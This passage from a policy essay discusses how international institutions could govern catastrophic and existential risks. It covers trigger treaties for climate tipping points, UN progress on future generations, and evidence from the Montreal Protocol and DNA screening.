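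No threshold would be right every time. Suppose the circulation has a 10% chance of coming close to collapse in any given decade, and the alarm sounds in 80% of decades when collapse is near and 20% of decades when it isn't. Over 100 decades, it would on average sound correctly 8 times and falsely 18 times, so fewer than a third of the alarms would be correct. Fisher and Sandberg warn that researchers can miss this problem if they study only systems that tipped, because those cases can't show how often the same signs appear when no tipping follows.

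Governments could still accept such an alarm if the first duties it triggered were cheap. Crossing a lower threshold might require extra monitoring and new national plans within six months. Crossing a higher one might require money to help farmers adapt and faster cuts in methane, a powerful but short-lived greenhouse gas.

Somebody then has to certify that the threshold has been crossed. If the members decided by consensus, a single oil exporter could block the decision. It would be better for three scientific groups to calculate the result separately from public data, as the asteroid centres do. Once two agreed that it had been crossed, the duties would begin unless a large majority of members voted to stop them. The Security Council reversed the usual veto in this way when it arranged for sanctions on Iran to return.

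Governments could abuse or evade the treaty in several ways:

- They could stop paying for the instruments, so that nobody had the data to raise an alarm.
- They could treat the threshold as a safe limit and delay all effort until they reached it.
- They could leave once the alarm sounded, unless the treaty made members carry out the first duties before their withdrawal took effect.
- They could manipulate the measurement. If the trigger were global temperature, a country could spray sulphur to stay below it while greenhouse gases kept rising.

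The last of these is an example of Goodhart's law, the idea that an indicator can stop being informative once people target it. Fisher and Sandberg also discuss this law.

The World Bank's Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility shows how a badly chosen trigger can fail. Ebola killed more than 2,200 people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo between 2018 and 2020, but the facility's insurance paid nothing for the outbreak because the terms also required at least 20 deaths in a second country. The bank had written the terms partly to suit investors, who wanted payouts to be rare and predictable. A treaty's members would have similar reasons to want its trigger to be met rarely and predictably.

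Some tipping points also give no warning, and a trigger would come too late for coral reefs, which may functionally collapse within a decade, according to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Catastrophic Climate Change* (2025). Trigger treaties look worth trying for slow changes that scientists can measure well, but they would be of little use against a nuclear war or an engineered virus.

### What became of three recommendations from 2017

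The Global Priorities Project held workshops in Oxford and Helsinki, gathered more than 100 proposals, and chose three with the help of over 50 researchers and policymakers.

It first recommended rules for solar geoengineering research, especially for outdoor tests large enough to harm other countries. One model was the Oxford Principles, under which scientists would publish all their results, involve the public, and wait for rules before anyone used the technology. Governments have not agreed on any such rules, and both Swiss proposals for a UN study failed. The American Geophysical Union, a scientific society, published voluntary ethical principles for this research in 2024.

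The next recommendation was to plan and rehearse an international response to a severe engineered pandemic. Such exercises can change policy. The Project notes that the US government bought enough vaccine for every citizen after a smallpox exercise showed how unprepared the country was. In 2021 the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Munich Security Conference ran an exercise in which terrorists released an engineered monkeypox virus, killing about 270 million people. This was close to what the Project had asked for, but a charity organised it and the participants couldn't commit their governments. In April 2025 the WHO held a two-day exercise with more than 15 countries, using an invented virus. Governments have therefore begun rehearsing together, but mostly not for extreme pandemics.

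The third recommendation, to build international attention to existential risk, has had the most visible success. The Project suggested a General Assembly resolution expressing concern. In the 2024 Pact for the Future, world leaders acknowledged "rising catastrophic and existential risks". Secretary-General Guterres had already called in 2021 for an effort to define and identify such risks. But nobody has created the Office of Existential Risk Reduction that the Project described, which could have begun as a small team inside an existing UN agency. The Project admitted that all its ideas for raising attention might succeed without producing any tangible result, and so far the attention seems to have produced none.

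It also considered making it a crime against humanity to recklessly create a significant risk of extinction, but decided against recommending this. Several major powers don't belong to the International Criminal Court, so their leaders might have little to fear.

### A voice for future generations

Some reformers want an official to speak for people who haven't been born. At the Rio+20 summit in 2012, campaigners failed to win a UN ombudsman for future generations. The Secretary-General raised the idea of a High Commissioner in a 2013 report, but that made no progress either.

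World leaders adopted a Declaration on Future Generations with the Pact in September 2024. According to the Stimson Center's *Who Could Be the Special Envoy for Future Generations?* (2024), negotiators had fought over every sentence for months. The declaration isn't binding. In it, governments only "take note" of the Secretary-General's plan to appoint a Special Envoy, according to the United Nations' *Paragraph 32(a)* page.

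Two weeks later a senior UN official, Guy Ryder, said the appointment would come "in the coming weeks", according to the United Nations University. Officials have since prepared a job description and budget. *Future Generations in Global Governance* (Tilbury, 2026) reports that the post was still empty in August 2026. The UN has been setting up a network of staff in its agencies to encourage long-term thinking, and Tilbury thinks this less visible work may prove as important.

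Supporters of the envoy have suggested ways to make the post work in a shrinking UN. *A UN Champion for Future Generations Cannot Wait*, from the British non-profit SOIF, suggests funding it with charitable donations. The United Nations University's *How a Special Envoy for Future Generations Could Help Rescue UN80* argues that an envoy could extend the current reforms beyond short-term savings. If Guterres doesn't fill the post before he leaves office, his successor will have to decide whether to keep it.

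The record of similar national bodies supports only modest expectations for an envoy. Wales has a commissioner for future generations and Finland has a parliamentary committee for the future, but Israel let a similar commission lapse in 2006 and Hungary merged its independent ombudsman into a larger office in 2012. The Global Priorities Project found little evidence on whether such posts work. It worried that ministers might ignore a weak commissioner, or stop thinking about the future because it was somebody else's job. It also worried that the commissioner might spend most of their time on pollution or cultural heritage. An envoy could help keep neglected threats on the agenda, but couldn't order anyone to deal with them.

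### Do treaties work?

The broadest evidence on treaties comes from a 2022 review of 224 studies by Steven Hoffman and colleagues. It found that most treaties had failed to produce their intended effects, except in trade and finance. Enforcement was the only design feature that seemed likely to help, and it is the weakest part of treaties on existential threats.

That result can't be assumed to hold for every treaty, because the studies covered subjects as different as human rights and shipping. In 2016 Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu found that joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty made countries less likely to seek nuclear weapons, even after accounting for uninterested countries being more willing to join. Inspectors and the threat of sanctions may explain part of the difference.

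The most successful case is the ozone layer. In 1985 scientists reported a hole in it over Antarctica, and two years later governments adopted the Montreal Protocol. The treaty at first required rich countries to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals, and members have since phased out about 99% of the substances it controls. UN scientists expect the ozone layer to recover by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica. In 2009 Paul Newman and colleagues estimated that uncontrolled growth in ozone-destroying chemicals would have destroyed two thirds of the layer by 2065.

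The treaty deserves much, though perhaps not all, of the credit. James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that many countries made their early cuts for their own reasons, since several cut faster than the rules required. But the protocol's design helped later. Scientists review the evidence at least every four years, and members can then tighten the limits on chemicals already covered, by a two-thirds majority if they can't reach consensus. The new limits bind every member without another round of ratification. A shared fund pays poorer countries' extra costs. These features meet several of Fisher and Sandberg's conditions, which suggests that an ordinary UN treaty can adapt if its members allow it to.

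The Montreal Protocol survived serious cheating. In 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported, based on air samples, that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since 2012. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again.

Other threats lack most of these advantages. CFC-11 drifts around the world and shows up in air samples, but a secret virus or a stolen AI model doesn't. Refrigerator makers had cheap substitutes for these chemicals, and no country's military power depended on them. A government that relies on nuclear weapons has no substitute for them.

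Synthetic DNA may be the closest match. Fairly few companies make most of it, and screening orders costs far less than giving up the product. Governments could borrow the protocol's restrictions on trade with non-members and agree to buy DNA, and the machines that print it, only from countries that require screening. A supplier that refused to screen would lose customers instead of gaining them. The agreement wouldn't stop a state that made its own DNA, but it could close one of the easier gaps without a world authority.
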